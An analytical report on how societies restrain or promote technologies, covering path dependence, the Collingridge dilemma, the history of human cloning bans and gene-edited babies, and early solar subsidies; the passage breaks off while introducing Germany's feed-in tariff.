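# Why societies slow some technologies and speed up others: human cloning, solar power and the lessons for AI

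## What it means for a society to slow or speed up a technology

Societies influence which technologies people build, how soon, and in what form, through laws and public money and, less formally, through professional codes and protest. Scholars disagree about how much these efforts achieve. Some hold that a technology that works well and costs little will arrive no matter what anyone decides. Others find that the choices of particular groups shaped even everyday machines such as the bicycle and the typewriter.

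In 1996 researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Thirty years later, there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. By contrast, governments paid for solar panels in bulk when solar electricity cost far more than electricity from coal or gas. Someone who knew only the prices and capabilities of 2000 would have predicted very few solar panels and might have expected at least a few cloned children.

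### Efficiency and value to society

In this report, efficiency means how much a technology gives its users of what they want, relative to its cost to them. The definition deliberately leaves out external costs and benefits, which are effects on people who neither buy nor sell the technology and so are not reflected in its price.

A technology's value to its buyer can differ from its value to society, as two examples with invented figures show. A furnace costs a factory owner $100 a year and saves $130 worth of labour, so the owner gains $30 and buys it. But its smoke does $50 of damage a year to the neighbours' health, so society as a whole loses $20 (130 − 100 − 50). A solar panel costs a household $1,000 over its life and takes $800 off its electricity bills. The household would lose $200, so it doesn't buy the panel. If the panel would have displaced coal power whose smoke does $300 of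 harm downwind, society forgoes a gain of $100 (800 + 300 − 1,000).

A tax of a little over $30 a year would stop people from adopting the furnace, and a subsidy of a little over $200 would persuade them to buy the panel. These small sums change both decisions because the buyer would gain little from the furnace and lose little on the panel. If the furnace saved its owner $1,000 a year, the same tax would make no difference, and only a much higher tax or an enforced ban would keep people from using it.

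External costs can be very large. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new hazards, cites an estimate that respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004 because of tighter controls. It also explains that markets and governments tend to miss such costs early on because the benefits of an innovation usually come soon and go to identifiable buyers, while the harms come later, are unexpected and are spread across many people.

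### The levers

Governments hold most of the means of slowing or speeding up a technology, though not all of them:

- Research funding: the US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew.
- Bans: many countries forbid reproductive cloning, that is, cloning meant to produce a born child.
- Licensing and liability: an American drug maker needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, and damages claims from sick workers drove asbestos manufacturers into bankruptcy.
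- Subsidies and guaranteed prices: Germany promised owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years.
- Public purchasing: American missile and space programmes bought most of the early integrated circuits.
- Export controls: Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway.
- Professional norms: in 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off certain gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories waited until a conference the next year had settled on safety rules.
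- Protest: in 1975 demonstrators occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl in West Germany, and no plant ever went up there.

Some measures act on invention, meaning the first working version, and others on deployment, meaning its spread into use. A society can have an invention and choose not to deploy it, or widely deploy something invented abroad. Cutting research funding does little to slow the spread of a technology that already works, and a purchasing programme has nothing to buy until a working version exists.

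A society may also want to delay a technology, prevent it, or change its form. Regulators let cars spread, for example, and then changed them by forcing manufacturers to clean up the exhaust. Restraint, a decision not to develop or use a technology that some actor could gain from, may delay the technology or prevent it. A moratorium, a temporary halt while people study a question, is openly meant to delay it.

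Measuring a delay requires estimating what would have happened without the policy. Suppose a country bans a device in 2000 and the device appears in 2025. If engineers could not have made it work before 2010 even without the ban, the ban delayed it by at most fifteen years, not twenty-five. While a ban still holds, no one can tell whether it has prevented the technology or only delayed it. Even a delay is useful because it gives people time to study the harms and prepare for them, but people who would have benefited from the technology have to wait.

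### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and economic incentives fix which technologies appear and in what order, whatever societies decide. On this view, the levers can change when a technology appears but little else. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends this view for AI and cites the smuggled British machinery as part of its evidence.

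Determinists rely heavily on cases of simultaneous discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He could cite about 150 independent discoveries and inventions that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed in 1922. He also noted that scholars had been rediscovering this idea for centuries. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once is the case that needs special explanation. Many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and other people made them again.

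*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tested the claim on a much larger scale, using more than 40 million journal articles and the Disruption Index, which measures how often later papers cite a new paper instead of the older work it builds on. The study counts papers that independently displaced the same older reference as one discovery made several times. Such cases were common enough to support Merton's main argument, although their numbers follow a long-tailed distribution rather than the Poisson distribution in his model. The measure is indirect, since two papers can displace the same reference without having made quite the same discovery.

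Simultaneous discovery shows that individual inventors are replaceable, and Merton was arguing about the role of individual genius. It is much weaker evidence that societies are replaceable. One of Merton's conditions is that enough investigators have turned to the problem, and he names "emerging social needs" among the things that turn them. Independent discoverers, he wrote, respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. A government that defunds or outlaws a field changes that condition, and a list of discoveries from fields where no government did so cannot show what happens then. A determinist can fairly reply that when one government withdraws, it leaves the field to others. How widely a restriction applies, and how much there is to gain by breaking it, therefore matter more than how often simultaneous discovery occurs.

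MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) rejects the idea that technological trends are inescapable, and warns that a public which believes a trend is inescapable will make it so by not resisting. Its main example is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because the electric power industry had swayed consumers decades earlier. The example is modest, since both kinds of refrigerator keep food cold and the industry's influence determined only which kind people bought, not whether they had one.

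### The social construction of technology

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) account for such choices between versions by describing development as variation followed by selection, in which many designs exist at once and some survive. Looking back, people arrange the survivors in a line and treat the rest as oddities, but the bicycle's history does not fit such a line. Lawson's "Bicyclette" failed commercially, although standard histories treat it as a step towards the modern bicycle. The same histories dismiss several safer versions of the high-wheeled penny-farthing that manufacturers did sell.

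On their account, selection depends on "relevant social groups", each of which shares one understanding of what the object is. A defect counts as a problem only if it is a problem for some group. Young sportsmen rode the high-wheeled bicycle, but women were not supposed to. In 1885 a magazine conceded to a young lady that cycling might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

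Pinch and Bijker's best case is the air tyre. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not consider vibration a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at its looks. When the tyre was first fitted to a racing bicycle, spectators laughed again until it outran every rival. Before long no serious racer used anything else. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem, because the argument ended when people came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. They add that speed was not the natural test of a tyre, since racing on a track differs from riding on a road.

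The tyre really was faster, though, and redefinition would not have helped a slow one. The groups chose what to measure, but the result depended on the tyre's physical properties. This matters for efficiency, because "what its users want" depends on who the users are and what they have come to care about. Pinch and Bijker concede that their programme had yet to connect such histories to wider politics, where most of the levers listed above operate.

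### Path dependence

Path dependence occurs when early choices make one technology cheaper or better supported, so that later choices favour it. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrated it with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it. The winning side need not be the better one, and paying a few individuals to switch would achieve nothing.

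In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers of two equally likely types who arrive in random order. Suppose type R values A at 10 and B at 8, type S values A at 8 and B at 10, and every purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers. At first each type buys the technology it prefers, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once the lead passes 20, the extra value of A (more than 20 × 0.1 = 2) outweighs the S buyers' preference for B, so everyone buys A from then on and its lead can only grow. In general the threshold is (*b* − *a*)/*s*, where *a* and *b* are what A and B are worth to type S before anyone has adopted them and *s* is the gain per adopter. B becomes locked in the same way if its lead over A passes a matching threshold.

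The outcome can also be poor. Suppose all buyers are of type R, and each purchase of B would raise its value by 0.3, compared with 0.1 for A. After more than ten purchases, B would be worth more than A after the same number. But the first buyer compares 10 with 8 and chooses A, the next compares 10.1 with 8 and does the same, and no one ever buys B.

Timing is crucial for policy because the subsidy needed to shift buyers to B grows with A's lead. In the example with two types of buyer and equal gains of 0.1, a subsidy of just over 2 per purchase would lead every buyer to choose B when A and B have equal sales. Once A is 100 sales ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 12. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, therefore concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in. His model is simple and assumes that buyers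 cannot wait, that they do not guess what others will do later, and that no firm cuts its price to win the market.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the famous historical example, the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. Then touch typing appeared, taught from the beginning on Remington's keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices owned, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Retraining a typist was expensive while changing a machine's keys was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David judged that the industry had standardised on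 "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the record of early competition, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Average speeds in the ergonomic studies favoured Dvorak by about 2 to 6 percent, far below the 20 to 40 percent in the Apple advertisement that David quoted. This objection weakens David's example more than the mechanism it was meant to illustrate. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the weak claim that the past influences the future from the strong claim that it traps people in choices that no longer suit them. QWERTY is poor evidence for the strong claim, and David himself said that his story did not establish how much of the world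 works this way. A government hoping to speed up a technology can rely on a claim between the two, that early support lowers later costs, whether or not the alternative would have been better.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why governments often act late even though acting early is much cheaper. His explanation is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, control "has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In Arthur's model, the subsidy of 2 is enough only early on, when nobody can yet say which technology deserves it.

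Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted decisions people could correct later. That meant keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure.

Outcomes since then have been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have controlled many environmental and safety hazards well, often because a new technology did harm in a familiar way. A novel engine still emits known pollutants, and regulators can predict their effects without understanding everything about the engine. Control usually came late and against organised opposition. The article predicts more difficulty when harm arises in a new way, when the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is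 a broad, loosely defined capability.

### Whether there was anything to restrain

All of this assumes that a society that goes without a technology has given something up, which has to be checked case by case. Suppose the furnace from the earlier example saved its owner only $90 a year. Nobody would buy it at $100, and a law against it would look like successful restraint but change nothing. Subsidies raise the same problem, because some of the money goes to people who would have bought the product anyway. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects historical cases, uses a suitably strict standard. Some actor must have had reason to expect substantial value from the technology and must have passed it up because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor.

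The standard is hard to apply because technologies improve as people fund and use them. A technology that a society shunned from the start will look expensive and unreliable decades later, and its poor performance may be a result of the restraint rather than a reason to discount it. A fair test requires estimating what the technology would plausibly have become with ordinary investment, and who would then have wanted it.

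## Human cloning: restricted before anyone could do it

Spain made human reproductive cloning a crime in 1988, eight years before Dolly the sheep was born, and by 2005 more than thirty countries had banned it. But the bans may have little to do with the absence of cloned children. Until 2013 nobody could grow a cloned human embryo for long enough to get stem cells from it, and it is unclear how many people would want a cloned child even if a clinic could offer one safely.

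### How nuclear transfer works

Dolly's makers used somatic cell nuclear transfer, in which the nucleus of a body cell replaces that of an egg. Gouveia, Huyser and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, review the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A technician removes the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg. In human eggs they are invisible under an ordinary light microscope. Early workers stained them and used ultraviolet light, which damaged the egg. Polarised light avoids the damage, and switching to it raised the share of monkey eggs that became blastocysts (embryos about five or six days old) from 1 to 16 percent.
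2. The technician fuses a body cell with the emptied egg, using an electric pulse or an extract of inactivated virus. The pulse can make the egg start developing too soon, and caffeine helps to prevent this.
3. An electric or chemical stimulus sets the egg developing, as a sperm would in ordinary fertilisation.
4. Substances in the egg reset the transplanted nucleus. A skin cell's DNA carries chemical marks that switch genes on and off to suit skin, and the egg has to replace these with the pattern of a newly fertilised egg.
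5. The embryo grows in a dish for five or six days. Scientists can then take stem cells from it, which destroys it, or a doctor can transfer it to a womb.

Research cloning means making cloned embryos for their stem cells. Its supporters usually call it therapeutic cloning, because a patient's immune system should not attack tissue that has the patient's own DNA. Research cloning shares every step but the last with reproductive cloning, so anyone who perfects one comes closer to the other.

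Most failures result from incomplete resetting. Genes switch on at the wrong time or not at all, the placenta develops poorly, and many pregnancies miscarry. Gouveia and colleagues list excessive weight, organs of abnormal size, breathing trouble and weak immunity as problems in the animals that reach birth. Some cloned mice have died early with pneumonia, tumours or dying liver tissue.

Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, according to a history of cloning forecasts by the media scholar Dave Karpf. For animals in general, Gouveia and colleagues say in one passage that 1 to 5 percent of attempts produce normal, viable offspring, and in another that 5 to 10 percent do.

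Primates were even harder to clone. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020) recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* that a South Korean team under Hwang Woo Suk announced cloned human embryos in 2004 and eleven stem-cell lines from cloned embryos in 2005, and that both claims were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its attempts to clone monkey embryos, and in 2007 reported stem cells from some of the embryos. In 2013 the group obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, with caffeine as the decisive ingredient, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. Gouveia and colleagues consider it realistic to expect about one in ten human eggs used for cloning to reach the blastocyst stage.

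Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu's group in China announced the first monkeys cloned in this way in January 2018. About 80 cloned embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. The group had less success with cells from adult monkeys than with cells from fetuses, which matters because copying a living adult requires adult cells. In 2024 Chinese researchers reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo.

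The 2018 monkeys needed about 40 embryos per birth. If human embryos did as well, and one egg in ten yielded a usable embryo, a single birth would take roughly 400 eggs (40 ÷ 0.1). American egg providers typically received around $5,000 per round of collection, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey by opponents of cloning. At ten eggs a round, the eggs alone would cost about $200,000, which many people could afford. Each birth would take about three pregnancies, two of which would end in loss. The women who supplied the eggs and carried the pregnancies would bear physical risks, as would the child.

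### Laws and funding bans

Some countries had laws against human cloning before Dolly. Spain's 1988 law named cloning explicitly, and Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 covered it by implication. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) explain in *Variations and voids* that other early laws left gaps because their drafters had defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and cloning doesn't use sperm. Britain's 1990 Act had this defect. Parliament outlawed reproductive cloning in the Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, later held that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos after all, which left research cloning legal under licence.

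The first American restrictions limited federal funding but left private laboratories free to try cloning humans. In 1994 President Clinton barred federal funding for embryos created for research, and Congress wrote a similar rule into law the next year. After news of Dolly broke in February 1997, Clinton told federal departments not to fund the "cloning of human beings".

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, claimed authority over human cloning. It said in a letter that existing law already required anyone who wanted to clone a person to apply for its permission, and that it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The letter went only to the ethics boards of research institutes and medical centres. The New Atlantis dismisses the letter, saying the FDA never followed it up, but the agency did stop work at one laboratory a few years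 later.

Members of Congress introduced a cloning bill within days of the news about Dolly. It proposed a civil penalty of up to $5,000, about the price of one round of egg collection, which would have done little to deter a rich client. A 1998 bill from Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a $1 million fine. Neither came to a vote, and the United States still had no federal ban in the mid-2010s, when The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* counted seventeen states with bans on reproductive cloning. Seven of them also banned research cloning. More than half the states had no cloning law, including Oregon, where Mitalipov worked. Louisiana passed a ban in 1999 but let it expire in 2003.

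A 1998 protocol of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead". It binds only the states that ratify it. By 2017, 23 of the 47 members had done so, according to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017).

The number of countries that ban reproductive cloning depends on what counts as a ban. Of the thirty countries that Pattinson and Caulfield examined in 2004, twenty-three had national laws that prohibited it or, as in Israel and Russia, imposed a moratorium. China relied on ministerial rules and India on guidelines. No country expressly permitted it, and Pattinson and Caulfield thought regulators would probably respond quickly to an attempt where no law covered it. The survey is old, but Greely judged in 2020 that the laws had not changed substantially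 in two decades, and that many countries had never banned reproductive cloning.

### The dispute over research embryos

Hardly any politician defended reproductive cloning, yet neither the US Congress nor the United Nations managed to ban it, because members could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research too. People who regard a cloned embryo as a human life thought a law that banned only transferring it to a womb would be worse than no law, since laboratories could still make embryos but would have to destroy them or keep them frozen forever. People who hoped the research would lead to medical treatments would not accept a ban on making the embryos.

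In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban both kinds of cloning, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The same thing happened in 2003. In 2007 the House rejected a bill against reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204.

The United Nations had the same argument on a larger scale. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning only. According to Langlois, some states objected that this would implicitly endorse research cloning, while those that wanted to pursue research cloning could not support a total ban. In 2003, the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years, according to the United Nations record. In November 2004, the committee avoided another divisive vote by giving up on a treaty and settling for a declaration.

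The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Each side could read that wording its own way, and the declaration is not binding. France voted against it and Germany voted for it, although the two had started the process together. The record of the debate (United Nations, 2005) shows that the vote had little to do with cloning children. The delegates of China, India and France said they opposed reproductive cloning even though they had voted no. Singapore's delegate complained that there was "still unanimity" on banning reproductive cloning and that others had hijacked the initiative.

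UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took the question up again in 2008. Its expert working group recommended a binding convention that year, more dialogue in 2009, and a convention again in 2010. When Germany and Brazil resisted, a committee member asked them why a convention was premature in 2010 if they had thought one timely in 2001. Some developing countries wanted a convention because they had no rules of their own. The committee's chairman came to believe that agreement would never be possible, because the real dispute was about the status of the early embryo. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. By 2015 its member states had become more open to a ban, but Langlois reported no practical progress in 2017.

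Anyone who thought of opening a human cloning clinic could see that almost every government opposed the idea, including those that had never passed a law against it. The lack of a treaty is therefore poor evidence that governments were indifferent.

### The forecasts of inevitability

While governments argued over human cloning, some people insisted that it would happen anyway. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human being before anyone could prohibit it, wrote in WIRED magazine in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf reviewed the magazine's back issues and found the same forecast repeatedly. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism. The March 1998 cover showed a fictional cloned girl, born in 1999 and created by scientists who had ignored Clinton's funding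 ban. The February 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months. It quoted Michael Bishop, president of Infigen, a cattle-cloning company that closed in 2003 after losing a patent case. Bishop had no doubt that somebody was already cloning humans, because it was "too bloody easy".

Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, both said they had begun cloned pregnancies, but neither ever announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens commanded them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid in 1997 and set up a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia. The FDA stopped the work there, so Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it was claiming fourteen cloned children. It never allowed independent tests, and few people outside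 the movement believe its claims.

Karpf blames the failed forecasts on a romantic picture of the lone genius who breaks the rules. Biology needs laboratories, equipment, colleagues who check one another's results, and years of funding for work that may lead nowhere. In his view governments supply most of that funding, so they have a large say in the direction of science. He is right about the lone genius, but for the years in which WIRED made its predictions, the difficulty of the science is enough to explain why they failed. Mitalipov's group followed the rules in those years and used thousands of monkey eggs, and it still could not get a usable monkey embryo.

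### Why nobody seems to have tried since

Greely is puzzled by when people announced plans to clone a person. Several groups did so between 1997 and 2004, when nobody could do it. The announcements stopped once scientists had made cloned human embryos, in 2013, and later cloned monkeys. A secret birth is possible, since nobody could recognise a clone without comparing its DNA with the donor's. But people like Seed were never secretive, and by 2020 Greely could not find anyone even boasting that they would clone a person.

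Law explains some of what would-be cloners did. The FDA stopped Clonaid in West Virginia, and Clonaid's move to the Bahamas is consistent with an attempt to avoid regulation. But if bans were the main obstacle, cloners should have gathered in the many countries without one, and there is no sign that they did. No one seems to have taken advantage of the lapse in Louisiana either, although the FDA still claimed authority there. The prospect of future bans may partly explain this, given what Pattinson and Caulfield expected of regulators. A clinic would need years of work before its first birth, and its backers would have to assume that a ban would come first.

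A second possibility is that cloning is too dangerous. Langlois notes that supporters and opponents of cloning mostly agreed that an attempt would be unethical for now, given the record in animals and the risks to mother and child. This would keep responsible doctors away even where no law forbids cloning. But if this were the reason, interest should have grown as the technique improved, and instead it fell. The danger also restrains only those who care about it, and a selfish customer could ignore harm that falls on the child.

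Social rejection is unlikely to be the main reason cloning is still dangerous. Companies have cloned dogs, horses and cattle commercially for years, and a champion polo team plays on cloned ponies. The US National Institutes of Health gave more than three dozen grants for cloning-related research on nonhuman primates between 1991 and 2004, according to The New Atlantis. Biologists have had ample opportunity to make cloning reliable in animals, yet most attempts still fail.

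Karpf puts more weight on professional sanctions. The scientists in WIRED's story about the cloned girl would have had to lie to their ethics board and falsify their annual reports. If they were discovered, the whole team would have lost their jobs and the junior members would have become unemployable, for an experiment that would probably fail. The threat of sanctions explains better than law or danger why no one with the skill to clone children tried, even though people without it talked about doing so. Mitalipov, for example, never attempted a pregnancy with a cloned human embryo. The explanation works less well for private companies, whose founders don't depend on a university, and the threat to careers has not deterred every scientist from creating children by forbidden methods.

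Perhaps few people want a clone. A cloned child would be a younger identical twin of the donor, with a different upbringing and a mind of its own, and most infertile couples have easier ways to become parents. If so, the bans forbid something that few people would do anyway. Greely doubts that the desire has gone, because there are still bereaved parents and there are more self-absorbed billionaires than in 1997, some of them openly seeking immortality. One such customer would be enough to produce one clone, so weak demand alone cannot explain why there are none. It does help explain why no industry lobbied to lift the bans. The determinists Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue, relatedly, that cloning pays off too slowly to test their view.

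The last explanation is that a rival technique took away most of research cloning's medical purpose. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding a few genes, and a year later he and James Thomson each did it with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells are a close substitute for research cloning because they carry the patient's own DNA, and they require no eggs or embryos. When the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", he had a dish of such cells, as Landymore (2026) explains in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*. Someone with his aims in 2000 would have needed a cloned embryo.

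Reprogramming cells does not produce a child, so the new technique cannot have satisfied people who wanted one. But it left anyone trying to clone a child with fewer experts to hire, because fewer laboratories now had a reason to learn how to clone human embryos. This effect took time, since Mitalipov's success came six years after the first reprogrammed human cells.

These explanations suggest that restraint had some effect, but less than the long list of laws implies. Until 2013 the bans prohibited something no one could yet do, though the American funding rules may have slowed the research that eventually made it possible. After that, anyone trying to clone a person needed scarce skills, hundreds of eggs, a number of willing women and an indifference to sick or dying infants. Few people wanted a clone, and almost every government condemned the idea. Fairly mild pressure can hold back a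 technology that offers so little to those who would have to take the risk. The delay so far is at most about thirteen years, or about eight if the 2018 monkeys are the better guide to when a live human birth became realistic.

### Gene-edited babies

Scientists and governments objected to editing the genes of future children for much the same reasons they had objected to cloning, but it was done anyway. CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, dates from 2012. In November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had used it on embryos that became two babies, and a third was born some months later. At the end of 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Greely suspects that the sentence discouraged some imitators and made others more careful about where they work.

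The first edited babies were born about six years after the new gene-editing tool appeared. More than twenty years after Dolly, Greely knew of nobody who had even transferred a cloned human embryo to a womb, apart from unsupported claims in the early 2000s. He Jiankui risked his career and freedom much as a cloner would have, so sanctions cannot explain the difference. The main reason is probably that cloning is technically harder. Gene editing starts from an ordinary fertilised egg, which fertility clinics know how to grow and transfer, and it does not require resetting an adult nucleus, the step that ruins most clones. Editing may also appeal more to parents. Greely asks why anyone would settle for a copy of an existing person when they could try for an improved one. Investors also seem to prefer editing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that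 they would work towards editing embryos safely enough for use in pregnancies.

Many legislatures acted on human cloning before the technology worked, but some acted on gene editing only after He's experiment. The Science Council of Japan warned that creating gene-edited babies in Japan would not be a criminal offence, because most of the country's rules on human embryos were guidelines without legal force. On 17 July 2026, parliament passed a law that bans implanting a gene-edited embryo in a human or an animal, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reported. Basic research stays legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before they start, and the government can order changes. The law takes effect in July 2027, a year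 after its promulgation, and leaves cloned embryos to an existing law on cloning, according to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2026).

Japan kept research legal and banned only implantation, an arrangement that opponents of research cloning had refused to accept at the United Nations. Its researchers can keep learning how to edit embryos, so the law will have to prevent more uses as the technique improves.

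### R3 Bio and the "brainless clones"

In 2026 the idea of cloning people came back as a possible source of spare organs. In March, *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing* (Mullin, 2026) described R3 Bio, a Californian start-up. The company proposed to replace laboratory animals with "organ sacks", bodies that contain the usual organs but no brain and so cannot think or feel pain. Alice Gilman, one of its founders, said the long-term goal was to make human versions as a source of tissue and organs.

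A week later MIT Technology Review reported that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones", copies of a customer with just enough brain to stay alive, which could provide a kidney or a liver. He had speculated about moving the customer's own brain into a younger cloned body. Extracts in Slashdot's *Startup Pitches 'Brainless Clones' To Serve the Role of Backup Human Bodies* mention a 2023 letter to supporters with a technical plan for "body replacement cloning". According to investors, a main purpose of the fundraising was to try the techniques on monkeys at a base in the Caribbean. The magazine found no evidence that R3 Bio had cloned a person, or any animal bigger than a rodent.

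R3 Bio rejects the report. In a statement quoted by Silicon Canals, the company said that Schloendorn "never made any statement regarding hypothetical 'non-sentient human clones'". It called any allegation that it intends to create human clones "categorically false" and said it does not work with live non-human primates. In a separate notice on its website, the company complains of sensational coverage and describes its work as microscopic structures in cell culture. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) mocks that notice for never addressing whether the coverage was accurate, although the statement to the magazine had done so bluntly. Nothing suggests that the company's investors support human cloning. Gilman's remark is consistent with the denial, since a human organ sack need not be a clone.

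If the magazine's account is right, it weakens the argument from lack of demand. Reprogrammed stem cells can supply matching cells, but scientists still have no reliable way to grow a whole organ from them, according to Landymore. A cloned body would in theory provide every organ at once, so the medical motive for cloning, which Yamanaka's method removed, could return in a more disturbing form. Safety and public opposition would still be obstacles. Jose Cibelli, one of the first scientists to attempt to clone human embryos, told MIT Technology Review that the idea "sounds crazy" and asked how anyone could demonstrate its safety. According to the magazine, supporters of these plans kept quiet for fear of a public backlash. Greely told Wired that people would probably accept that a body with no brain at all feels no pain, but he still expects a strong "yuck factor".

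## Solar panels: subsidised until they were cheap

Governments banned human cloning, which few people seem to have wanted, but for decades they subsidised solar panels, which were a bad buy without the subsidy. Meanwhile, the price of a module (a finished panel) fell from about $100 a watt in 1975 to about $0.25 in 2025, in 2024 dollars, according to *Ray of Hope* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). The subsidies contributed to this fall only to the extent that buying panels lowered their price.

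A watt here means a watt of output in full sunshine. A house roof holds a few thousand watts of panels, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Over a year, a panel in cloudy Germany averages about a tenth of its rated output.

### Satellites, oil platforms and Japanese roofs

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned about 6 percent of the sunlight it received into electricity, and cells like it cost hundreds of dollars a watt. The American space programme bought them anyway, starting with the Vanguard 1 satellite in 1958, because nobody could refuel a satellite and the cells were a small part of the cost of a launch.

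On Earth, the first buyers of solar panels were far from power lines. In the early 1970s Elliot Berman, a chemist backed by the oil company Exxon, cut the price from about $100 a watt to about $20. He used silicon that chip makers had rejected and left out features that only satellites needed. Oil companies put his panels on offshore platforms to power warning lights, which was cheaper than sending boats with fresh batteries.

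These customers would have bought panels without a subsidy, but there were few of them. Sales for use on the ground overtook sales for space only around 1980, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). A typical factory then made one megawatt (a million watts) of modules a year, at a cost of about $29 a watt in 2015 dollars.

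After the oil embargo of 1973, the US government took up solar power as a possible replacement for imported fuel. From 1975 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a federal programme that paid companies for research and bought their modules in batches, each with a stricter specification than the last. The programme aimed to bring modules down to $0.50 a watt by 1986, in 1975 dollars, but missed by a wide margin. By then oil was cheap again, the Reagan administration had cut the research budget, and Congress had let a tax credit for homeowners lapse.

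Japan kept up the research programme it had begun in 1974, and its electronics firms found a small market in pocket calculators. In 1994 the government started to pay households half the cost of a rooftop system. It lowered that share as costs fell, to about 3 percent in the 2005 budget year, the programme's last. Over those years the price of an installed system fell from about 2 million yen a kilowatt to under 700,000, and Japan's solar capacity grew from about 30 megawatts to 1,400, for a time the most in the world.

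### Germany's feed-in tariff

Japan mainly subsidised the purchase. Germany subsidised the electricity, through a feed-in tariff, which is a guaranteed price, fixed for years, for power fed into the grid from a favoured source. The city of Aachen had tried the idea in the 1990s, when it paid solar owners enough to cover their full costs. The national Renewable Energy Act of 2000 worked like this:

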